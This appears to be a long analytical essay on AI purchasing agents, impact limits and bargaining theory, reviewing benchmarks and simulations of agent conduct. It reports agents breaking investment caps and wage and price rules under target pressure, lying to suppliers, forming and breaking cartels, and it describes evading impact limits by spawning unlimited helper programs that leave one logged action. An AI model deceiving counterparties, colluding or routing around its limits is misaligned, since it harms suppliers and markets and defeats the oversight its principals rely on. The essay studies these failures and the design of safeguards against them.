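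Other readers objected that the result depends on how one defines a satisficer. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, she gains nothing from a tenth and has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser with a cap on its utility. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer that chooses a complete strategy in advance, rather than one move at a time, could plan to refuse the 9 paperclips without rewriting itself. An agent that already expects to meet its threshold also has no need to change, although it still could. The argument therefore shows that a threshold is an unreliable safeguard, but not that every satisficer will remove it.

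The split agent already maximises over price, so it matters whether the agent rewrites itself only if the new version loses the impact limits. Setting up a helper without limits would have the same effect. In the example where each unit of impact takes $3 off the price, an agent with a limit of 4 pays $78. A helper with no limit could push the price down to $60, saving the principal $18. The agent's own log would show only one action, starting a program.

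A comment under Armstrong's post adds that the helper may continue after the original agent has what it wanted. A purchasing helper might keep pestering suppliers after the firm has bought its part.

The risk is again greatest where the shadow price is highest. If extra impact wouldn't get the agent a better price, a helper without the limits offers no advantage over one with them.

The reply is to make limits pass to delegates. The agent's impact and the impact of everyone working for it count towards one total:

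agent's impact + impact of all its delegates ≤ L

An agent that has used 1 unit of its 4-unit allowance can give its helpers at most 3 units in total, and they can pass on no more than they received. The running total in Chen's insurance scheme uses the same idea. A default-deny list can go further and block the agent from starting any other programs.

Limits are easiest to apply to programs on the firm's own computers. But an agent might also hire a broker who works on commission, or persuade another buyer to put pressure on the seller. The firm can write its limits into the broker's contract, but it would have to rely on the broker's account of what happened. A limit on effects, such as the supplier's total losses, would in principle cover everyone involved, but it brings back the problem of working out who caused those effects.

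### What language models do with limits

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests whether language models keep to rules when breaking them would help with an economic task. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases in which a model manages a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs an online platform. The model acts through tools, so a program can check the model's actions directly against most of the rules.

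All eight models broke rules, at overall rates ranging from 8.5 per cent for GLM-5 to 40.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. These rates exclude cases where the model took no action.

Ling and colleagues report the most violations in the two settings where pursuing the objective moves the agent directly towards a one-sided limit. Cutting costs moves a wage-setting agent towards the minimum wage, and raising revenue moves a platform agent towards a legal price ceiling. Leaving out the small model, the average violation rates were 35.3 per cent for wages and 46.2 per cent for platforms. These averages also include cases about privacy, discrimination and deception, so the results for three numerical limits show the effect more clearly. Each figure below is the simple average of the rates for the eight models.

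| Limit | Nobody asks for a violation | The user asks for one | Someone else presses for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one risky investment | 38% | 0% | 24% |
| Minimum wage | 5% | 82% | 18% |
| Price ceiling | 47% | 76% | 42% |

In the first row, GPT-5.4-mini broke the investment cap in 92 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 94 per cent when given only a return target. None of the eight models broke it when the user asked them to. Ling and colleagues compare this with companies where a performance measure gradually weakens a rule it doesn't cover. The models seem to detect an improper request more easily than an improper way of meeting a target.

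The minimum wage shows the opposite pattern, with few violations until the user asked for one. So a model doesn't always break a limit when its objective gives it a reason to. A test that uses only improper requests could make the same model look very safe or very unsafe, depending on the rule.

Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 periods with memory of earlier periods, and raised the performance target after every ten. In the portfolio setting, no model broke the cap in the first ten periods. Once no lawful trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5 per cent, and was 84.0 per cent in the last ten periods. There were no violations in runs where the target stayed at its first level. GPT-5.4 had broken the cap in only 2 per cent of the separate unprompted cases, but broke it in every period after the target went up.

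In the wage setting, the final target of 2,200 yuan a month was below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid an illegal wage in at least some of the last ten periods, and the other three never did.

These results support the critic less than they seem to, because the pressure that made the agents break their limits came from a target, and a target is an aspiration level. A satisficer that can't reach its threshold has to fail or break a rule, and most of these agents broke the rule. An agent told to get the best return within the cap would always have had a permitted option, even if the return was disappointing. Similarly, a purchasing agent can't honestly meet a price target below the seller's cost, but it can still look for the lowest price available. The experiment had no group of agents that maximised without a target, so it isn't clear evidence against maximising.

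It also tested whether models obey rules they can break, whereas the formula for the split objective excludes any plan over the limit. A trading system that rejected any order above the cap would have prevented these violations. That kind of block is possible for a number in an order, but not for every effect on a supplier.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found a similar spread. Among 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets, violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 per cent, and most models violated constraints at a rate of 25 per cent or more. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, which suggests that explaining the rule more clearly would not have been enough. One model had no violations, so a high rate isn't inevitable, though here too the pressure came from targets.

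The trained buyer in the Amazon experiment is the closest thing to a price maximiser that kept to a limit, and it almost never went over its budget. That limit was easy to measure, and a buyer looking for a low price gains nothing by exceeding it, so the limit's shadow price was zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a buyer would keep to a limit on messages or pressure, where going over might save money.

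## How an agent moves a price, and which means are harmful

The split objective puts no limit on price, so the designer needs some reason to think that price is safe to maximise. One reason is that a purchase offers only so much to win. The seller of the machine part won't go below its reservation price of $60, so once the price has come down to $80, the agent can save at most another $20, however hard it tries. If the seller's reservation price is s and the buyer's is b, the price p of any deal satisfies

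s ≤ p ≤ b

and the buyer can never gain more than b − s. An agent with the goal of making as much money as possible has no such ceiling, because more money or influence would always be useful to it. A purchasing agent that has reached $60 has nothing left to gain.

The ceiling on an agent's gain follows from the payoffs in a sale and needs no experimental support. But it limits only the gain, and it deters an agent from using a harmful method only if the agent loses something by using it. Suppose a false claim would take $1 off the price and cause the supplier $500 of damage. An agent that doesn't pay for the damage still gains $1 by making the claim.

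The floor can also move. A seller's reservation price is roughly the higher of its cost and the best offer it has from another buyer. If another factory has offered $75 for the part, the seller won't go below $75, but the agent can bring that down to the seller's cost of $60 by persuading the other factory that the part is faulty. The floor can fall below cost once the seller has made a part to the buyer's specification, because the money is already spent. If nobody else wants the part, the seller may accept anything above its scrap value, say $10. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An agent that reopened the price at that point could gain up to $90 from the purchase instead of $40.

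Some sellers don't defend their floor. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put one AI agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices in December 2025 and made another its chief executive. Journalists talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The bound therefore holds only against a seller that knows what its goods are worth and refuses to sell for less.

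### Nine ways to lower a price

Most ways of lowering a price change what one side believes about the other, or what one side could get elsewhere. The table lists nine of them and what a count of resources and actions would include for each. The entries follow from how such counts work and aren't measurements.

| Means | What the count includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low offers and counter-offers | One message each | Very little |
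| Patience | Nothing | The seller's cost of waiting |
| Seeking quotes | One message per supplier | The time suppliers spend on quotes |
| Truthful disclosure | One message | Any breach of another supplier's confidence |
| Bluffing | One message | The falsehood |
| Threats | One message | The pressure on the seller |
| Obtaining private information | A few searches or file reads | Whether the agent had a right to it |
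| Coordinating with rival buyers | One or two messages | The competition the seller loses |
| Damaging the seller's alternatives | One message | The sale the seller loses |

By this count, the tactic with the largest impact is asking ten suppliers for quotes, which is also one of the most honest.

By offering $62, the agent shows the seller where the talks might end without claiming anything about the world. If the seller accepts, the agent pays $62. The main risk is that the seller takes offence and leaves.

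Waiting can move a price because delay often hurts one side more than the other. A seller who is paying to store the part may lower the price after a month. Waiting uses no messages, so a strict limit on messages could encourage the agent to wait. Waiting is usually fair, but if a small workshop has to pay wages on Friday, an agent that holds back its answer until Thursday night can do as much harm as one that makes a threat. To tell harmful waiting from fair waiting, the designer would need to know about the workshop's finances as well as the number of days the agent waited.

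An agent can bring the price down by showing the seller a real quote of $90 from a second dealer, or it can bluff and say the quote was $70. The two messages differ by one digit, and only someone who can see the real quote can tell which is true. In milder forms of bluffing, an agent can refuse to reveal its $100 budget, hint that money is tight, or say that it can't go any higher when it can, as the trained buyer in the Amazon experiment did. Whoever writes an honesty rule has to decide which of these it forbids.

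An agent that tells a seller "I'll buy from the other dealer" is giving a warning, because it describes what the agent would do anyway. "I'll tell your other customers that your parts fail" is a threat, because doing it would hurt the seller without getting the agent a part. If the threat works, the agent never has to carry it out, so its log contains only one message and a good price.

An agent that knew the seller's cost was $60 could offer $61 and refuse to go higher. It might learn the cost from published accounts, which is harmless, or from a file the seller forgot to protect. Reading the file costs nothing and changes nothing, so a spending limit would not prevent it and a count of external changes would not include it.

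Coordinating with other buyers takes just as little effort. Suppose the seller has one part, and two factories value it at $100 and $90. If they bid against each other, the price rises to about $90. If the first factory emails the second and it agrees to stay out, the price could fall to $60, saving the first factory up to $30. The first factory gets the part either way and only the price changes, so an impact score that leaves out price would show no harm. Falsely telling the second factory that the part is faulty would lower the price in the same way, without needing its agreement.

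### Training for profit and its effect on honesty

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots*, tested how an agent's honesty changes when training rewards it only for money. They had pairs of language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice, salt and tinned tuna. They drew reservation prices at random, always with the buyer's above the seller's, so every pair could gain from a deal. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Pairs that never reached a deal earned nothing.

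Sometimes both sides knew both reservation prices, sometimes only one side did, and sometimes neither knew the other's. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations along with the true reservation prices and scored honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading anyone, and 4 meant helping the other side against the agent's own interest.

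Miceli-Barone and colleagues first ran five models without extra training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When only one side knew both reservation prices, that side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, which mostly means misleading claims and not plain lies. Even so, the side that knew more got only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus, when theory predicts it should get most of it. The researchers attribute this to the other side's ambitious opening offers, which pulled the price towards them.

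They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to play one role against an untrained copy of itself. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Nothing in the reward encouraged deception. The table shows the results for two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, in games where the trained agent knew both reservation prices and its opponent knew only its own.

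| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Fall in honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | 0.72 |

For the machine part, a shift of 0.45 would be worth $18. The CISPO seller, whose honesty fell the most, also had the largest drop in the share of games ending in a deal, at 28 percentage points compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. Its average profit also rose by less than the GRPO seller's.

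These results also count against the claim that bargaining outcomes are bounded. On average, the CISPO seller's price exceeded its own reservation price by 1.025 times the surplus, which would mean a price of $101 for a machine part worth $100 to the buyer. The buyers were a small model making mistakes, and a competent buyer would refuse. But an agent that maximises price will meet some weak opponents, and the bound gives little protection then.

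The trained buyers' price advantage was about 0.45 when they knew the seller's limit and the seller didn't know theirs, but 0.12 to 0.21 when neither side knew the other's. They had practised only in the first situation, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a buyer that has learned to use a seller's limit has more to gain from finding it out.

When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the price moved towards the seller and fewer pairs reached a deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues report in their main text that total welfare fell by up to 0.14 of the surplus. In their appendix, they give that figure for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer, and 0.08 for two trained agents. Either way, the loss comes from trades that would have benefited both sides but didn't happen.

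The honesty scores are harder to interpret than the prices. In one game between two trained agents, the seller opened by saying it wanted a fair price that benefited both parties and asked for $7.00 for a bag of salt worth $6.17 to the buyer. They settled at $6.50 in the next round, and the judge gave the seller 0 for honesty. The researchers note that the trained agents' language stayed bland while their offers became extreme. If the judge sometimes treats an extreme offer as a lie, part of the fall in honesty scores reflects harder bargaining. In the buyer experiments, even the untrained seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions.

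The experiment has other limits. It trained only one small model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and an AI did all the judging. Every game was a single encounter, so a liar had no reputation to lose, whereas a supplier who catches a purchasing agent in a lie can ignore its later claims. The experiment is good evidence that a reward based only on money can make a model less honest, but weak evidence about how much honesty a larger model would lose if it dealt with the same suppliers every month.

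### Lies and cartels in simulated shops

Much more capable models have lied for profit in simulations run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2* benchmark, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5 told at least two lies that a count of its messages would not detect. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It told a competing supplier that it was already paying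 $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged for months, although it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks.

The models also coordinated on price. Inc. Russia describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost $1.50. Its competitors agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately dropped its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. Management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on them.

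Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed splitting up the products and setting minimum prices. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. That is encouraging, but Opus 5.5 kept lying to suppliers, so improvement in one kind of conduct doesn't guarantee improvement in another.

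Several models tried to weaken their rivals' alternatives. Opus 5 offered competitors wholesale discounts if they kept retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 plans to supply a competitor in order to control the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

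These games are limited evidence. Inc. Russia reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the researchers regarded the benchmark as a source of individual observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models. Futurism's headline describes the instruction as maximising profits "at all costs", which encourages ruthless play. Real shops have shown that telling an agent to make money doesn't make it good at doing so. Anthropic's 2025 office shop ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an instruction to generate profits, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, and the later newsroom shop gave its stock away. These shops therefore provide little evidence of what a skilled agent would do.

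### When sellers undercut one another

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) cites earlier studies in which simple learning programs settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. In the paper's own simulation, language models instead undercut one another until most firms failed.

The simulated market had five firms selling the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 per unit of stock and $2 a day in overheads. Every day it set a price and decided how much stock to buy. Customers compared three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest. The results below come from three runs for each model.

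| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

With Gemini, the firms cut their prices below cost and most failed. The last surviving firm then charged more than three times its cost, so customers' early savings didn't last. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the firms survived on thin margins.

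Giving customers more prices to compare made the collapse worse. When they could see all five firms' prices, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had instructions to price above cost. Such an instruction is much weaker than software that rejects prices below $1.

Andon Labs' agents formed cartels, while the agents in Karten and colleagues' *Agent Bazaar* ruined one another by selling below cost. This may be because only Andon Labs' agents could exchange messages; firms in *Agent Bazaar* saw only their rivals' past prices. But the models and markets also differed, so we can't tell from these games how much the messages mattered. Selling below cost is also a poor way to maximise profit unless it drives out competitors, so the collapse in *Agent Bazaar* is better evidence of bad pricing than of hard bargaining.

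It does show that an agent can do damage without lying, threatening or colluding. Every price in the collapse was an honest offer, and any count of actions would treat each one as a single ordinary decision. The firm that deploys an agent can't prevent such damage alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can cover.

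Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market where one dishonest operator controlled several of the twelve sellers and passed off poor cars as good ones. Whenever one of its identities got too many bad reviews, the operator replaced it with a new one. Buyers made about ten bids per step when the operator controlled three sellers and about six when it controlled nine. Some of that drop was because fewer good cars were on sale. But buyers also became more suspicious of listings in general, and honest sellers lose trade when that happens. Replacing identities also evades a limit on each account, as splitting purchases between accounts does.

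### What an honesty rule costs

If a designer forbids an agent to lie, threaten or collude, the agent can still bargain hard in many ways. For example, a purchasing agent can ask five suppliers for quotes, find that the best is $75, and open at $62 with the original seller. It can refuse to pay $80, show the seller the $75 quote, and buy elsewhere if the seller won't beat it, all without saying anything false.

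The experiments give this reply some support. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' games with untrained models, ambitious opening offers moved the price more than misleading claims did. In the Arena, according to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol still won after refunding its customers $655 over six games, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5. This shows that a shop can be profitable without keeping every dollar it could get away with, though paying refunds isn't the same as being honest with suppliers.

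The single-player results in Vending-Bench 2 don't show an obvious reward for lying either.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and refused most refunds |
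| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

GPT-6 Astra made the most money and did not lie, so an honest agent can get the top score. But Astra may be better at running a business, and it might have made even more by lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Opus 4.8 of the kind seen in earlier Claude models, but the model also did worse on the benchmark. Its weaker results could have had causes other than honesty. Comparing different models can't separate the effect of honesty on earnings from differences in skill.

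It is no easier to measure how much an individual lie saved. After inventing a quote, Opus 5.5 got sodas for $1.00 instead of $1.35, a saving of 26 per cent. But the new supplier might have agreed to $1.00 if the model had asked for it without lying, in which case the lie saved nothing. To find out, Andon Labs would have to rerun the same negotiation without the false sentence.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot honesty against profit for their five untrained models and find almost no difference in profit. That comparison can't show how much profit an agent loses by being honest, because each model played both buyer and seller. Whatever a lying seller gained, the buyer running on the same model lost, so each model's average profit was about half the surplus however much either side lied.

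One of their side experiments comes closer. In the main experiment, the training program ranked each group of practice negotiations from worst to best and rewarded the agent according to rank. When the researchers trained buyers on the unranked rewards, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 instead of 0.36, and its price advantage was 0.40 of the surplus instead of 0.46. It would have paid $2.40 more for the machine part.

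The GRPO buyer's results suggest that even this figure may be too high. Without the ranking, it gave up about $3.60 on the same scale, but its honesty fell almost as much as before, by 0.30 instead of 0.35. So weaker training seems to have worsened the price whether or not it made the buyer more honest. Some or all of the CISPO buyer's $2.40 loss may be due to weaker training, and any remainder to telling fewer lies.

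## How limits on impact weaken or strengthen a bargainer

An honest agent can still bargain hard, but this takes messages and time, and an impact limit restricts both. The safety half of the split objective therefore affects the price even if the agent makes the best possible choice within its limits. The agent usually pays more as a result, but sometimes a limit helps it, because a seller gains nothing by pressing an agent that has no authority to concede.

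### Fewer quotes

Suppose each supplier's quote is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100. The chance that n quotes are all above a price p is ((100 − p)/40)<sup>n</sup>, which leads to

expected lowest of n quotes = 60 + 40/(n + 1)

The agent can expect to pay $64 with nine quotes and $70 with three. A designer who cuts the number from nine to three to spare suppliers' staff the work adds $6 to the expected price of each part. Most of the benefit comes from the first few quotes. The fourth saves $2 on average, and the tenth saves 36 cents.

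The limit costs more if suppliers undercut one another, because the price then falls only to the second-lowest cost. If each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $100, that price averages 60 + 80/(n + 1) dollars with n suppliers, or $68 with nine and $80 with three.

Today's agents might lose less than this, because they make poor use of a long list of suppliers. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it was shown, but the models that contacted more businesses didn't get better results. When the researchers gave agents only the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome. A limit of three suppliers may therefore do little harm if someone chooses the three well.

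### Patience

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two perfectly rational players would divide a sum of money if they took turns to make offers. Each player has a discount factor, d, which measures patience. If d is 0.95, a dollar agreed one round later is worth 95 cents now. The player who proposes first gets a share of

(1 − d<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − d<sub>1</sub>d<sub>2</sub>)

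where d<sub>1</sub> is that player's patience and d<sub>2</sub> is the other's.

To see why, let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. The buyer has to offer the seller only as much as the seller would gain by refusing and proposing next, so x = 1 − d<sub>2</sub>y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d<sub>1</sub>x. Solving the two equations gives the formula.

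When both sides have a patience of 0.95, a buyer who proposes first gets 0.51 of the surplus and pays $79.49 for the machine part. If the buyer's patience drops to 0.90, its share falls to 0.34 and the price rises to $86.21. The buyer is just as skilled as before, but waiting now hurts it more than it hurts the seller.

An impact limit can have this effect when several purchases share one allowance. Each message the agent sends to this seller is one it can't use elsewhere, so every round has a cost. Rubinstein also solved the game for players who pay a fixed cost per round. The first proposer gets the whole surplus if its cost is lower than the other side's, but only an amount equal to the other side's cost if its own is higher. Suppose the agent proposes first, a message is worth 50 cents to it in other negotiations, and a round costs the seller 10 cents. The agent gains 10 cents of the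 $40 surplus and pays $99.90. If the costs were reversed, it would pay $60.

The model assumes that both players know each other's costs and reason perfectly, so real negotiations are unlikely to be this one-sided. But it suggests that even a small cost per message for the buyer can matter a great deal if the seller's cost is even smaller.

A limit that ends the talks is different, because the seller loses the sale too. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of having to stop after every refusal, both sides become less patient by the same amount and the split stays close to even. The buyer loses more than the seller only if the seller has another customer waiting.

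### Stalling until the allowance runs out

Suppose the agent can make three offers and the seller knows this. Accepting a price doesn't count towards the limit, and the seller loses nothing by waiting. The seller refuses all three offers and asks for $99.99. The agent can't reply with another offer or write to another supplier. It accepts, and its principal gains one cent.

If refusing costs the seller something, the agent does better. Suppose each refusal costs the seller $2 in staff time, and round its final price up to $100. By refusing the third offer, the seller ends up with $98, so it would accept $98 at that point. It would therefore accept $96 as the second offer and $94 as the first. The agent opens at $94 and gets the part. With L messages and a cost of c dollars per refusal, the price is

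100 − c × L

until it reaches the seller's cost of $60. Ten messages would bring the price down to $80 and twenty to $60, so at this cost per refusal a limit of 40 would not raise the price at all.

The result changes completely if accepting a price also uses up a message. An agent with one message left can then offer $61, and the seller knows that refusing would end the chance of a sale. Rules about who may speak last therefore need as much care as the number of messages. In the bargaining games of *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a language model may make an offer only if the other side has a turn left to answer it. With a limit of two messages, the model that moves first makes the only offer, so in theory it should get nearly the whole surplus.

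Time limits also encourage stalling. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses automated negotiators that each have a firm, private deadline. In the only equilibrium, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent with that deadline concedes everything. Neither side can safely make a reasonable offer before then, because the offer would suggest an early deadline and the other side would do better to keep waiting. If the purchasing agent has 30 minutes and the seller has an hour, the purchasing agent waits 30 minutes and then pays about $100.

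Language models may not even make that last-minute concession. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. When the models saw the time limit only at the start, they closed 12 of 300 deals. When they also saw the remaining time at every turn, they closed 97 of 300. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they closed 98 to 100 per cent.

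Those failures hurt both sides, so they don't show which side a deadline favours. Models also varied in how much they benefited from seeing the clock. Still, the gap is large enough that a designer who can limit either time or messages should probably limit messages.

Stalling also works on people. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* describes three bargaining studies in which buyers negotiated over goods such as mugs and USB drives. An unexpected delay made them more likely to buy, and a 90-second delay sometimes also raised the price. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pooled earlier studies, found that high time pressure tends to make negotiators concede more and reach agreement more often.

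An agent that can send only a few messages can protect itself by getting other quotes before it haggles. Suppose it has six messages and each refusal costs the seller $2. If it uses all six to make offers to one seller, it pays $88. If it uses four to get quotes from other suppliers, the lowest quote averages $68, so the seller can't hold out for more than that. Offers in the two remaining messages bring the price down to $64.

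### Limits that stop an agent from giving way

Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to persuade the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. The most convincing way is to make that true, which the buyer could do by making an enforceable bet with somebody else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

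Schelling also gives a version in which a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A purchasing program could be in the same position if the firm's payment system rejected any price above $70. A seller who knew this would have to choose between a profit of $10 and none.

A message limit can also work as a commitment. Schelling mentions a messenger who carries an offer from so far away that nobody can send new instructions before time runs out. An agent that can send only one offer and can't accept any other price puts the seller in much the same position. The three-message agent lost because it could still accept the seller's price after its last offer. Without that power, its last offer would have been an ultimatum.

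A limit helps in this way only if the seller believes it. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, study negotiators who may be unable to concede or may only be pretending. Suppose the agent claims that it can't pay more than $70. The seller can accept and earn $10, or hold out for $80 and earn $20 if the claim is a bluff and nothing if it is true. Holding out is worthwhile if the seller thinks a bluff is more likely than not. A reputation for honesty therefore helps the agent, which offsets some of the disadvantage of an honesty rule. If the agent has no such reputation, the seller needs evidence, such as a signed authorisation or a ceiling published by the firm.

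The limit also has to be hard to change. In the house example, the seller can offer the person holding the bet a small sum to release the buyer. Many safety designs let an agent refer difficult cases to a person, and a seller who knows this will ask for a referral whenever a purchasing agent reaches its ceiling. The firm can refuse all such requests about price and still accept referrals about safety. Schelling notes that a reputation for never renegotiating makes such refusals believable, and a firm that buys thousands of parts has many chances to earn that reputation.

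Sellers can also get around a limit by adding charges it doesn't cover. An agent that can't pay more than $70 for a part may still agree to pay $15 for delivery, unless the limit applies to the total cost.

Limits on what an agent can discuss can also protect it from threats. A supplier might threaten to delay a different order unless the agent pays $95 for this part. If the agent has no authority over the other order and can't pass on messages about it, the threat has no effect. Schelling compares this to trucks that carry a sign saying the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. A default-deny list of permitted actions, adopted for safety, could provide the same protection.

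### When both sides commit

If both firms bind their agents, there may be no price that both agents can accept. Suppose two agents without limits would settle at $80, but the buyer's firm can set a ceiling of $70 and the seller's firm can set a floor of $90. Each firm decides without knowing what the other has done.

| | Seller has a $90 floor | Seller has no floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has a $70 ceiling** | No deal | $70 |
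| **Buyer has no ceiling** | $90 | $80 |

A ceiling earns the buyer $10 more if the seller has no floor and $10 less if the seller has one. In one equilibrium, each firm binds its agent half the time. A quarter of the negotiations then fail, and each side gains $15 on average, compared with $20 if neither could commit.

Stricter limits make this much worse. With a ceiling of $61 and a floor of $99, each firm binds its agent 95 per cent of the time in the corresponding equilibrium. About 90 per cent of negotiations fail, and the average gain falls to about $2. A firm that could see the other's limit before setting its own would avoid some of these failures, but each firm would then have a reason to commit first.

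Agents that can back down, but lose something by doing so, may still fail to agree. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes an earlier result by Vincent Crawford for negotiators who don't know how much the other side would lose by backing down. If a large loss is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement.

Commitment also loses much of its value when both sides can renew it before every round. Miettinen and Perea (2015) find in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* that such commitments reverse Rubinstein's first-mover advantage if they are visible and cost very little. When both sides' patience is 0.95, the first proposer's share falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a difference of about $1 on the machine part.

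### What to tell the seller

Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues for revealing a deadline, though it may look like something to hide. BizTimes' *Negotiations* reports that people in Moore's research who revealed their deadlines did better than those who kept them secret.

The theory of stalling suggests that an agent weakens its position by keeping its deadline secret. The seller doesn't know that its own chance of a sale is about to disappear, so it keeps waiting and the agent has to concede. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a proposer who alone knows the deadline presses for its preferred terms until the last period and then may give in. When both sides know the deadline, both know that waiting could lose them the deal. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*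 makes the same point about human negotiators.

An agent should usually tell the seller about a limit that would prevent a sale, such as being unable to buy after five o'clock. If it can't make offers after five o'clock but can still accept the seller's price, it should keep quiet, because the seller would lose nothing by waiting. Keeping quiet works less well with a regular supplier, who can count the agent's messages in one purchase and use that number in the next.

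A price ceiling needs similar care. A firm that is happy to pay $70 can reveal a fixed ceiling of $70, but revealing that the part is worth $100 would give the seller a reason to ask for more, much as a satisficer's threshold does. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of disclosure against a programmed counterparty that behaves the same way each time. In pairs of negotiations where both versions reached a deal and the agent had not already disclosed anything, adding one disclosing sentence lowered the agent's score by 0.30 to 0.32 on a normalised scale of surplus. If that scale corresponds to shares of the surplus, the loss on the machine part would be about $12.

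A purchasing agent needs to keep some facts secret and still be able to reach deals. In the same benchmark, software that blocked unauthorised purchases prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't reduce disclosure because it didn't read the messages. Another safeguard reduced breaches by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 per cent.

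### Provoking the agent into using up its allowance

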